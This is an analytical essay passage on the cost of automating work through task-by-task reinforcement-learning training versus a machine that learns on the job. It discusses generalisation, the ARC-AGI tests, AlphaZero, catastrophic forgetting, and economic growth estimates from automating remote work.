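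However, this pays for only one version of each task. "Process invoices" is a single statement in such a list, but a hospital and a building firm use different software, different approval rules and different names for the same things. If each task has 100 local variants, and the model needs another 1,000 training tasks for every variant, the total rises to between $4.7 trillion and $7.9 trillion, or $2.6 million to $4.4 million per variant. An employee who earns $100,000 and spends a tenth of her time on the task costs her employer $10,000 a year for it, so even the lower figure would pay for 260 years of her work on the task.

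The number of variants matters more than the price. One version of everything would cost $8 billion at the lowest figures above ($200 for the task and $240 for computing) and $180 billion at the highest ($2,000 and $8,000). Even at the lowest figures, 100 separately trained variants would cost about $790 billion, over four times as much as a single version at the highest.

A model that has learned 50 firms' invoices will not need to start again with the next firm, of course. Let g be the share of the training for a new variant that earlier training makes unnecessary. With 100 variants, the original cost is multiplied by

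1 + 99 × (1 − g).

| Training that carries over to a new variant | New training tasks per variant | Cost of 100 variants of everything |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | $4.7 to $7.9 trillion |
| 90% | 100 | $510 to $860 billion |
| 99% | 10 | $93 to $157 billion |

If 99% carries over, 100 variants cost only twice as much as one. Any remaining differences that the user can explain in the model's instructions add no training cost. Whether this method can cover the economy therefore depends mainly on generalisation, and a moderately high rate isn't enough, because 100 variants cost more than five times as much at 90% as at 99%.

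### Expert systems again, or a machine for adding skills

This looks rather like the expert systems of the 1980s. Companies then paid experts to state their rules, and now they pay experts to write tasks, worked examples and grading criteria. In both cases developers cover the work one area at a time. If they have to build a copy of each program and hire consultants to define a good slide, their models still can't learn the way people do. Covering all human work this way would then be extremely expensive and slow, and there is little reason to expect that a long list of trained skills will suddenly turn into general intelligence.

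The best reply to this argument accepts most of it. AI companies have built a process for finding valuable skills their models lack, making tasks for those skills and including the tasks in the next round of training. They could automate most jobs by repeating this process, even if the models never learned as efficiently as people do. Part of the process clearly exists. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, a catalogue of ready-made training material, advertises that each data set targets a specific, measured weakness of current models. AI also does a growing share of the work, so adding each skill may become cheaper. Models may eventually need less training for each new skill, until a few examples are enough.

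DEC's programmers had to work out how each new rule in their expert system would interact with thousands of old ones. On the production line, the expert only has to recognise good work, and RL training adjusts the model as a whole. The model also starts with the common sense that expert systems lacked. Because of these differences, the failure of Cyc is weak evidence against the production line.

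But upkeep is still a problem. Kourabi and Patel say that a developer buys a website copy once and reuses it for later models. If the real website changes its checkout page, though, those models will be practising on a page that no longer exists. The developer must then update the copy or hope that the model's skill doesn't depend on where the buttons are. DEC changed about half of XCON's rules every year for much the same reason. The production line avoids this upkeep only if its models generalise well, so both views depend on evidence of how well they do.

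### How far trained skills carry over

Optimists compare RL with pretraining. Language models trained on narrow collections of text did poorly outside them, but models trained on text about nearly everything acquired skills that nobody had chosen to teach. RL on a wide enough variety of tasks might have the same effect, and then nobody would need to make 1,000 tasks for every line in O*NET, let alone for every firm. The analogy is weakest on cost, because developers could collect billions of pages that people had already written but have to pay $200 or more for a typical RL task. They therefore reach the same variety much more slowly.

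Skills learned through RL sometimes transfer to other tasks. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken, although OpenAI hadn't explicitly trained it to. The model had learned to zoom in on pictures, reason about what it found and run calculations, and locating a photograph combines these skills. Anthropic's Claude models also improved at the video game Pokémon, apparently without training on it. These examples show that RL can do more than teach a fixed list of tasks, but not how often it does, because people report surprising successes and have no reason to report the thousands of tasks at which a model didn't improve.

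People who sell training tasks are less optimistic. An environment maker told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to produce but carry over less well to other abilities. Chetan Rane, who runs this line of products at Scale AI, said there was proof of some generalisation but that this had "fundamental limitations" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Both have a commercial reason to say so, since a company whose models generalised perfectly would need few new tasks. But ChinaTalk, which has nothing to sell to AI companies, also describes the gains from RL as often specific to one kind of work, such as making slides or using spreadsheets.

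A newer result is more precise, but nobody has independently checked it either. Reific, a startup that sells training environments with live data from factories, laboratories and phones, trained an open model on them and tested it on tasks it had not seen. The share it solved completely rose from 25.6% to 39.5%, with no loss on general tests, according to the company's own figures, reported in TrustList's *Reific* (2026). If the figures are right, training helped with new tasks, but the model still did not completely solve about six in ten of them. The optimistic case also needs the model to improve at work unlike anything in Reific's environments, and the figures do not show how much it would.

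AI companies' purchases are also evidence of how far training carries over to new tasks, though they can be read in two ways. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to train an agent to use the web. At $20,000 each, 300 copies cost $6 million. If practice on ten sites had been enough for all the others, OpenAI could have saved most of that money. But it may have bought hundreds because variety makes the skill general, in which case the purchase covers millions of sites and was a bargain.

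Differences between companies' models are harder to explain if models generalise strongly. Rane said in February 2026 that models were diverging more than they had been a year earlier, as some companies concentrated on programming and others on office work or consumers. If most skills carried over, a model trained mainly on programming should keep up in accounting without much accounting practice. The divergence suggests that it doesn't, although companies may simply be choosing the work their customers will judge them by.

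Rising test scores don't show whether a model needs less training for each new skill as it learns more of them. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index, but outsiders don't know which of those projects resemble its training tasks. A good experiment would train copies of one model on ten, a hundred and a thousand office programs, then count how many further tasks each copy needs to become reliable at a program that none of them has used. If that number falls from 1,000 to 10 as copies train on more programs, teaching one skill after another could cover the economy for roughly the price of a few years of one large company's computing. If it stays above 100, developers could still automate the tasks that millions of people do in nearly the same way, but they would have to leave most local variants to people or to a machine that learns them on the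 job.

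## What a machine that learns for itself would save

A bookkeeper who moves from a hospital to a building firm can learn the new job without 1,000 practice invoices. Somebody shows her the software and the approval rules, she makes some mistakes in the first week, and by the second month she knows which supplier tends to bill twice. A machine that learns for itself would do the same, so its owner would avoid most of the cost of training a separate model for each local variant of a task. The saving depends on three abilities, which are easy to confuse because people have all of them.

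### Three abilities

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Generalisation means doing well on cases or tasks that were not in the training data. Continual learning means that a system keeps and builds on what it learns while in use, without losing earlier skills.

A machine can have any one of these without the other two. Some factory robots can repeat a movement after a worker guides the arm through it just once, but they miss if the part lies five centimetres to the left, and on a simple model a second recording erases the first. An image classifier trained on a million labelled photographs can recognise cats in new photographs, but it needed all those examples and learns nothing after training ends. A spam filter learns continually, but it can need hundreds of marked messages for each new kind of junk, no matter how many kinds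 it has already learned to catch.

Each ability affects a different part of the cost of teaching. Suppose a firm wants to teach a machine 200 local rules, such as which manager approves which purchases, and each example costs $10 of an employee's time. A machine that needs five examples of each rule costs $10,000 to teach, and one that needs 500 costs $1 million. If the machine can work out half of the rules from the others, either cost halves. If it forgets everything at the end of each month, the firm has to pay for the teaching twelve times a year.

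Machines have usually been much worse than people at the first of these. Forbus, in *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, estimates that a person would have to live about 6,800 years to get as much exposure to Go as DeepMind's program AlphaGo had. He points out that an office assistant learns a routine task without hundreds of examples. The comparison is a little unfair to the machine because it leaves out what the assistant already knew from twenty years or more of learning to read, count and deal with people.

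### Buying skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposes such a measure by defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. This is how well a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill over a range of tasks, adjusted for how much the new situations differ from those it has already met. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at Go, one after 100 games and the other after 100 million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

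A score at a single task does not show how well a machine can learn for itself, because developers can raise the score as far as they like with unlimited data or built-in knowledge. IBM, for example, gave its chess computer Deep Blue 8,000 handmade features. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, so observers can infer some general ability. Chollet argues that they cannot infer this about a machine, because its skill may reflect its programmers' intelligence instead. He also quotes a 1958 remark by the computer scientist Richard Friedberg that people must either reduce an activity to a science so exact that they can tell a machine how to do it, or build a machine that can manage without being told.

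The dialogue in *On a measure of intelligence* raises the doubt that a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency. That is a reasonable doubt about the word, but it doesn't affect the cost. Chollet grants that performance at a task is the right thing to measure if the task, as specified, is all that anyone wants. An employer who only wants her invoices read has no reason to care whether the machine learned the skill for itself or the developer supplied it, but she should care if she will want something else next year.

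Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles, to make it hard for developers to raise a model's score by training it on more examples. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers does not help. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the foundation that runs the tests, explains how a developer could still raise the score through training. A model invents new puzzles, solves them and checks the solutions, and the developer trains it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, few of the test's rules would be really new to it.

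The foundation thinks this happened to the first two versions, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 referred to the puzzles' standard colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention the test. This is good evidence that the model had trained on such puzzles, but it does not show how many there were or how much they helped.

### AlphaZero

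DeepMind's AlphaZero can apply the same learning method to a new task, but it has to learn that task from scratch. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes in a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The network starts with random settings and plays against itself. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore several hundred continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone. Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results. A better network makes the next search better, so the system can improve without any human games.

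To learn chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and another 64 to train its network. One of those 5,000 chips would have needed about five years to play them all. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play 182,500, so AlphaZero played about 240 times as many.

AlphaZero's opponent, Stockfish, was among the strongest chess programs in the world and largely handmade. Experts had chosen the features by which it judged a position, such as pawn structure and the safety of the king. It examined 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000. AlphaZero overtook it after four hours of training. In a match of 100 games, according to ChessBase's *The future is here*, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. That match allowed a flat minute per move, which is unusual in chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018)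 then reported in *AlphaZero* 1,000 games in which each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, which is 57% of the points compared with 64% in the first match.

AlphaZero used the same algorithm and nearly the same settings for chess, Go and shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could manage all three, since game-specific programs had been the successful approach until then. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network from scratch for each game. The chess network takes in 119 layers of information about the board and chooses among 4,672 possible moves. The shogi network takes in 362 layers and chooses among 11,259 moves, so the chess network can't take a shogi position as input. A human chess player who takes up shogi already knows what a fork is and why an exposed king is in danger, but AlphaZero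 had to play another 24 million games to learn shogi.

Adding a game to AlphaZero takes little human labour. Somebody has to program the rules and decide how to represent the board and the moves, and AlphaZero then learns by playing against itself. This depends on having exact rules, because they let the program simulate millions of games and score each one correctly. An accounts department can't train a program to process invoices this way.

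Stockfish's developers later adopted learning too. *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes a small network, trained on millions of positions, that evaluates positions in place of the experts' features. The developers removed the handmade evaluation altogether in version 16.1.

### When a learner is worth its price

If each of N tasks costs F to automate separately, they cost N × F altogether. Suppose a learning machine costs L to develop, once, and f to teach each task. It is cheaper if

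L + N × f < N × F, or L < N × (F − f).

For illustration, let F be $3.4 million, which lies within the range given earlier for training a model on one version of a task. Let f be $50,000, enough for 500 hours with an expert who charges $100 an hour. There are about 19,000 tasks in a list such as O*NET. Then

19,000 × ($3,400,000 − $50,000) ≈ $64 billion.

A learning machine would be worth developing at any price below that, and the largest AI companies could afford such a sum.

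But nobody knows how to build such a machine, and the money might produce nothing. If the project succeeds with probability q, and the developer has to automate the tasks one by one if it fails, its expected cost is

L + q × N × f + (1 − q) × N × F.

This is less than N × F only if L is below q × N × (F − f). With a one in ten chance of success, the most a developer should spend falls from $64 billion to $6.4 billion. Someone who automates tasks one by one can also start with the most valuable and stop when the rest aren't worth automating. If only 1,000 tasks are worth it, a learner that is certain to work is worth $3.35 billion.

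Progress in narrow AI makes a learner less valuable. If better generalisation cuts F to $340,000, the limit for 19,000 tasks drops to $5.5 billion. But if keeping a skill current costs 20% of its original price each year for both kinds of machine, ten years of upkeep triples F and f. This raises the limit to about $190 billion, so a learner becomes more valuable.

### Copies and local knowledge

This calculation leaves out the main advantage software has over people. A developer can copy a trained skill to any number of sites for almost nothing, while every firm has to train its own bookkeepers.

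Suppose first that each learning machine, like an employee, had to learn its job separately at a cost of f. For a task done in the same way at S sites, training a narrow system once and copying it would be cheaper if F < S × f. With the figures above, that means more than 68 sites. Using a web browser is the same skill in millions of places, so training it in advance makes sense even if every machine could learn it unaided.

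Few jobs are quite the same everywhere, though. If adapting the narrow system to each site costs v, it is cheaper when

F + S × v < S × f, or S > F / (f − v).

If adapting the narrow system costs $40,000 per site, the developer needs more than 340 sites. At $50,000 or more, no number of sites is enough, because adapting the system costs at least as much as teaching a learner the whole job.

In fact a learning machine would also be software. Its owner could teach one copy the general skill, duplicate it, and teach each duplicate only the local knowledge, at a cost of w. Comparing this with narrow systems across N tasks and S sites per task gives

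L < N × [(F − f) + S × (v − w)].

Copying no longer gives narrow AI an advantage, and the remaining difference is between v, the cost of adapting a narrow system to a new site, and w, the cost of telling a learner what is different there. Suppose w is $5,000, or 50 hours of a colleague's time, and each task has 100 sites. If 99% of the narrow system's training carries over from one site to the next, v is $34,000 and a learner is worth up to about $119 billion. If 90% carries over, v is $340,000 and the limit is about $700 billion. If v is no more than w, the limit is $64 billion again. So most of the possible saving comes from local knowledge, provided that many sites need work different enough to require new training but not so different that a person would need a new education.

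### The macrophage and the slides

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, contains the best-known example of this. At a dinner, a biologist said that her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel objects that it isn't worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the laboratory's next small task. He argues that human workers are valuable because they don't need a training process built for each task.

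In an invented example, the biologist spends two hours a week on the dots and her time costs $60 an hour, so the task costs about $6,000 a year. Labelling 2,000 images at a minute each would cost $2,000, and two months of an engineer's time perhaps $30,000. The classifier would take more than five years to pay for itself, and the laboratory may change its stain before then. If 1,000 laboratories prepared slides identically, they could split the cost at $32 each.

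AI can also reduce the engineer's work. If a coding model cuts it from two months to two days, the classifier costs $3,500 and pays for itself in seven months, so the example is weaker now that models write most code. But Patel also says that a job involves a hundred things a day that need judgement and context, and that these change daily. If the biologist's 2,000 hours a year consist of 100 such tasks of equal size, each costs $1,200 a year, and a $3,500 classifier takes almost three years to pay for itself. Someone also has to identify and describe each task and check the results.

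One reply is that developers can specialise a model in stages. A legal software company might spend $10 million on fine-tuning a model for law in general, $1 million on each of 20 countries, and $20,000 on each of 5,000 law firms. The shared stages then add only

($10 million + $20 million) / 5,000 = $6,000

to each firm's bill, for a total of $26,000. Large firms could easily afford that, and could pay for a further stage for each department. The difficulty is at the bottom, where the biologist's laboratory has nobody to share with.

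The last stage need not take much computing. Low-rank adaptation, a common form of fine-tuning, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, compares these additions, each taking up about as much memory as a short phone video, to sticky notes in a cookbook. They work well for small changes, but not for turning a cookbook into a motorcycle manual. Most of the expense is in collecting the examples, as with the labelled slides.

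Putting background material in the model's input avoids the training altogether. Several models can take in one to two million tokens at once, and two million is about 25 novels. A laboratory could put its protocols, a year of messages and fifty labelled slides into the input and ask about the next slide. But the model has to process this material again for each new conversation. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, 200 requests a day with a million tokens of background each would cost $50,000 over 250 working days, or less if the provider discounts repeated text.

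Stored notes are cheaper because the model, or a program around it, writes down what it has learned and later looks up only the part it needs. Transformer likens this to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. A note such as "the March slides are overstained, ignore pale rings" is probably as good as a memory. It is less clear that notes can convey what a macrophage looks like, because people have this kind of knowledge but can't put it into words.

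Patel argues against the idea of training everything once. He says that people underestimate how much knowledge specific to a company or situation most jobs require, and that models have no robust and efficient way to acquire it. He accepts that common tools such as browsers are an exception. Better tests of how models learn in use have appeared since he wrote this.

### Learning a game without instructions

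The third version of Chollet's test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games that the player has never seen. At each turn the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then plan how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little.

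The score counts moves. If people's baseline for a level is h moves and the model takes a, the level scores

(h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above the human standard. A model that needs twice as many moves as people gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and the first of five is worth only one fifteenth of a game. Computation inside the model is free, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, because only moves affect the score. So the test measures sample efficiency in experience, whatever the thinking costs.

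The foundation reports that humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. An average person might not finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public games' records that the average human tester would score 48%.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A player could score about the same by matching people on the first level of one game in thirteen and completing nothing else. Researchers could raise such scores by hand-building a harness, the software around a model that manages its memory and tools. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers built while looking at only three of the games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another game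 the model scored 0% with and without it. The official ranking excludes such aids because the skill researchers add this way helps with some games and not others.

By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry notes forward. Astra scored 99.9% in a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories with OpenAI's own tools. At its highest effort setting in that harness, it used fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from AI.

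Memory made a large part of the difference. In July, OpenAI examined why its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, and found that the standard setup deleted the model's reasoning after every move. The model still had a record of its moves and brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew long, the setup also deleted the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and replacing old material with summaries raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result because it sells both the model and these settings, but ARC Prize's two results for Astra also suggest that memory helps.

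Astra wasn't trained during the games. It learned each one by taking notes, in its own compressed notation, on where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next. This is strong evidence against the view that a model with fixed weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) can't learn anything substantial while in use. *ARC-AGI-3* had argued in spring that language models still depended on task-specific training. Astra's result weakens that claim, unless OpenAI had trained it on many invented games of the same kind. The private games were designed to differ from the published ones, which makes such preparation harder but not impossible.

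Learning this way was sample-efficient but expensive. The run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each they completed. The difference in cost will probably shrink as computing gets cheaper.

Unlike a job, each game also has fixed rules, a definite end, and moves that always have the same effect in the same situation. A new bookkeeper deals with rules that change and colleagues who contradict each other, and may not learn for months that she made a mistake. Each game takes a person only minutes, so a high score doesn't show that a model could keep accumulating local knowledge for a year, or that what it learned in one game would help it in the fiftieth.

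### Why models forget, and why companies keep them fixed

Keeping knowledge in the weights would avoid the limits of notes and long inputs, but new training tends to destroy old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

A model with only two adjustable numbers, x and y, can show how it happens. Suppose the model does task A well when x + y = 2, and task B well when x = 0. If both numbers start at zero, training on A raises them equally, to x = 1 and y = 1. Training on B then lowers x to 0 but leaves y at 1, since y doesn't affect B. The sum is now 1, half of what A requires. Training on a mixture of A and B would instead lead to x = 0 and y = 2, which works for both tasks.

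Mixing old examples with new ones is therefore a standard remedy. It adds to the cost of every update, and someone has to keep the old examples. OpenAI built several generations of models on one pretrained model, so Transformer overstates the problem when it claims that developers have to retrain a model on everything it has learned plus the new material. But those were large updates planned by specialists, and a learning machine would have to make small ones every day at each site.

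Google researchers have tried to build networks that keep learning in use. Their Titans design, first published in December 2024, adds a small memory module that changes its own weights in response to unexpected input, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning, from November 2025, makes some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly, so that new information needn't overwrite old. HOPE, a model built this way, outperformed standard designs on several tests.

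Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that HOPE was probably just forgetting a little less. The model had at most 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, perhaps a thousandth as many as a leading model, and the researchers did not test whether it could pick up new skills in real settings. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that his results were enough for continual learning. Liu also noted that people still prepare the training data. A machine that learned as people do would have to gather its own experience and work out what problem it faced before it could learn.

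Even if the technique worked, companies would have reasons to keep models fixed. If a model learned from everyone's feedback, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning ones could gradually make it forget its original training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Liu added that when several parts learn at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake.

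These risks belong in the cost comparison, because testing is part of the programming cost. If each copy of the learner does 20 tasks, the number in an average occupation, then the 19,000 tasks at 100 sites each from above require 95,000 copies, each of which gradually becomes a different model. Retesting every copy four times a year at $5,000 a test would cost $1.9 billion a year, which hardly affects the comparison. At $500,000 a test it would cost $190 billion a year, and the learner would soon cost more than it saved in all but the most favourable cases. Owners would presumably test the shared model thoroughly and the local changes cheaply, which is easier if the changes are stored as notes that people can read and delete than if they are spread across billions of weights, where a bad lesson is hard even to find.

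## Whether transformative change has to wait for a learning machine

Narrow AI could lead to transformative change in two ways. Developers could automate most white-collar work one task at a time. Or they could automate a single field, AI research, and have the automated researchers invent a learning machine, which would then learn everyone else's work. People may also build a learning machine before either happens, in which case transformative change would come only after that machine existed.

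### One task at a time

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025 that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work even if algorithmic progress stopped, provided developers had "enough of the right kinds of data". He thought the salaries at stake easily justified the cost of collecting that data. His colleague Trenton Bricken expected white-collar work to be automated within five years, even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model".

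When Patel asked what data they had in mind, Douglas suggested combining pretraining with RL. If a developer could pretrain a model on recordings of every screen in America, the model would start out competent enough for RL on long assignments. Long assignments are often easier to judge than short ones because anyone can see, for example, whether a website stays up and whether people like it.

A month later, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) replied that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped, and that more data would not change this much. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays for his podcast, and rated them five out of ten. His main complaint was that they never got better at working for him. Claude 4 Opus could technically rewrite his transcripts,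 but he still paid a person to do it. He compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners, each sent away after one mistake and replaced by another who has only written notes to go on.

Nobody can test either forecast directly, because both assume that AI progress stops, and it hasn't. But we can get some idea of which is closer to the truth by checking the premises of the argument that transformative change doesn't need a learning machine.

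Premise 2 is that enough valuable work is well defined or can be made so. Epoch AI used a language model to sort the tasks in O*NET and found that people could do about 34% of them entirely from home with a computer. But the top five tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three in only 18%. A system that did every remote task perfectly would therefore do the core of fewer than one in five occupations. Employment could still fall by more than that, because employers can regroup the remaining tasks into fewer jobs. If ten clerks each spend a tenth of their time on work that must be done on site, one clerk can do all of it.

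On cost (premise 3), Douglas is right about the totals. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* puts knowledge workers' wages at tens of trillions of dollars a year, more than the $4.7 trillion to $7.9 trillion it would cost to train 100 separate variants of every task. But developers have to decide variant by variant. If a variant costs $2.6 million to train and each employee's time on the task costs $10,000 a year, automating the task for 52 employees who work in the same way would recover the training cost in five years. With six employees, it would take 43 years. Training is therefore worth the cost for common procedures but not for most local ones, unless training on one variant carries over very well to others.

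Patel had several doubts about premise 4, which concerns speed. A model has to finish two hours of work on a computer before anyone can score it. Developers had no stock of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the internet. Even the apparently simple idea of training models on problems with checkable answers took two years to develop, from GPT-4 to o1. Bricken replied that people practise the hard parts of a long task separately, and that models could too.

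Douglas and Bricken also expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. A user could tell one to do her taxes, and it would go through her email, chase missing invoices and file the form. Patel bet on 2028. The best model completed 53.9% of AutomationBench's business workflows in November 2026, so Patel's date looks better.

Other results favour Douglas. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that in March GPT-5.4 won or tied 83% of comparisons on GDPval, while the best system completed about 4% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Patel would have expected that gap. But by November the Remote Labor Index figure had risen to 41.3%, although no model had learned to improve on the job the way his editors do. Task-by-task training, with better models and tools, can evidently automate more whole projects than he thought.

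### The tasks that stay with people

Automating most of the work in a process can change its output surprisingly little. Suppose a process takes a year and a machine makes a share p of it instant. The rest still takes 1 − p of a year, so the process becomes

1 / (1 − p)

times as fast. That is 2 times at 50%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. If a new medicine takes ten years and only three of them are desk work, perfect automation of the desk work speeds it up by a factor of 1.4.

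The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to the whole economy in 2017. When machines make some tasks very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and growth comes to depend on whatever is essential and hard to improve. Farming is the usual example. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* says that mechanisation helped shrink it from 90% of the economy to 0.8%, so even a vastly better tractor would now add little to total output. Growth can still become explosive in such models if machines take over everything, including research. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh later examined how wages depend on whether there is a limit to the complexity of tasks people can do. Without a limit, people always have work left to do and wages can keep rising, provided automation advances slowly enough. Wages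 collapse if there is a limit and machines reach it.

Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 2024, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, is among the lowest. He took about 20% of the work in the American economy to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within ten years, a figure from a study of computer vision. He put the savings on those tasks at about 14% of their cost:

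0.20 × 0.23 × 0.14 ≈ 0.0064,

or a little over 0.6% more productivity after a decade (0.66% with his unrounded figures). The number is small mainly because of what went into it. The savings came from early experiments in which a chatbot helped people work, and the 23% reflects what it cost to build a separate vision system for each task. If machines did all remote work for almost nothing, neither figure would apply.

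Epoch AI worked out that case. Its formula is

Y = [0.34 × R^ρ + 0.66 × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where Y is output, R is remote work and N is all other work, here measured so that each equals 1 today. The elasticity of substitution, σ, expresses how easily more of one kind of work makes up for a lack of the other. At σ = 0.5, roughly the value economists use for food and everything else, unlimited remote work raises output to 1/0.66, or 1.52 times its present level. This is the speed-up formula again, with p = 0.34. If half of the displaced workers move to in-person jobs, output reaches about 1.9 times its present level, which is close to the doubling that Epoch AI gives as its pessimistic case. At σ = 10, which Epoch AI considers more likely, output grows more than tenfold.

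Both results assume that machines can do remote jobs completely. If people still have to do a small part of every remote job, that part limits R. In the next table, N stays the same and R grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p).

| Share of each remote job that machines do | Remote work | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 times | 1.4 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.4 times | 3.8 times |
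| 95% | 20 times | 1.5 times | 6.9 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 1.5 times | 31 times |

Automating 99% of the work instead of 80% makes little difference at σ = 0.5, but at σ = 10 nearly all of the gain comes from automating the last tenth, which is also likely to be the part that requires local knowledge of the job. The optimistic economic case for automating remote work therefore depends on narrow AI doing the tasks that are hardest for it.

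Epoch AI's evidence for a high σ comes mainly from the Covid-19 pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working from home in 2020, and output fell by only about 9%, much of it perhaps because millions of others stopped working altogether. Epoch AI grants that official figures may have missed a fall in quality, as when doctors saw patients by video, and that many of the tasks may have been remote all along. It argues that the latter would leave even more work for machines to take over. But people working from home mostly did the same work as before, so the pandemic is weak evidence about whether ten times as many spreadsheets would make up for a shortage of nurses. The other evidence, which is indirect, is a review of 682 estimates of σ for skilled and unskilled labour. It found that σ mostly lies between 1 and 3, and perhaps nearer 4 after correcting for selective publication.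 Values like these would put the results between the two columns.

An increase of 40% in a decade would be far larger than what the steam engine contributed. By Inference Magazine's figures, steam added 0.2% a year to productivity for twenty years and 0.38% a year for another twenty, or about 12% in total. But steam was only one part of the industrial revolution, which raised output for generations, and a one-off rise of 40% would fall short of that. Growth to nearly four times the economy's current size would probably be transformative. Inference Magazine expects AI to add 3% to 9% a year to growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end because of bottlenecks.

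Douglas worried about a decade in which machines do the office work while robots and new medicines lag behind. People would lose their jobs without living much better, and he thought governments would have to push AI towards science and robotics.

### Automating AI research first

The second route needs the premises to hold only for AI research, which suits narrow AI unusually well. Much of the work is programming, a program can score many of the results, and local knowledge is a small problem because the developer is also the employer. The cost also looks manageable. If AI research consisted of 200 skills and each took 10,000 training tasks at $4,400 per task, the tasks would cost $8.8 billion, less than Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

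*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes how this could lead to the automation of everything else. Companies first improve present methods until AI matches people at AI research. The automated researchers then make better and better software inside data centres, including a learning algorithm that needs no more experience than a person does. AI learns most other jobs only after that. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would give the machine about 300 years of experience. If each volunteer received $1,000 a month, covering all 894 occupations in O*NET would cost about $3.6 billion.

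Forethought argues that a learning algorithm developed in a data centre could work in a hospital, even if a network trained in the data centre would do badly there. A network that has learned chess is useless at Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was developed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, yet people use it for string theory. AI companies could also test for transfer during development, perhaps by developing a method on programming and mathematics, then trying it on a video game, specialised accounting software and an old government computer system.

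The distinction is sound, but the examples don't fully support Forethought's argument. AlphaZero relied on exact rules and millions of simulated games. The transformer needed an enormous new data set for each kind of material. Both algorithms worked in new fields, but neither learned from little experience there. People are the only learners known to work in new fields and learn from little experience in them.

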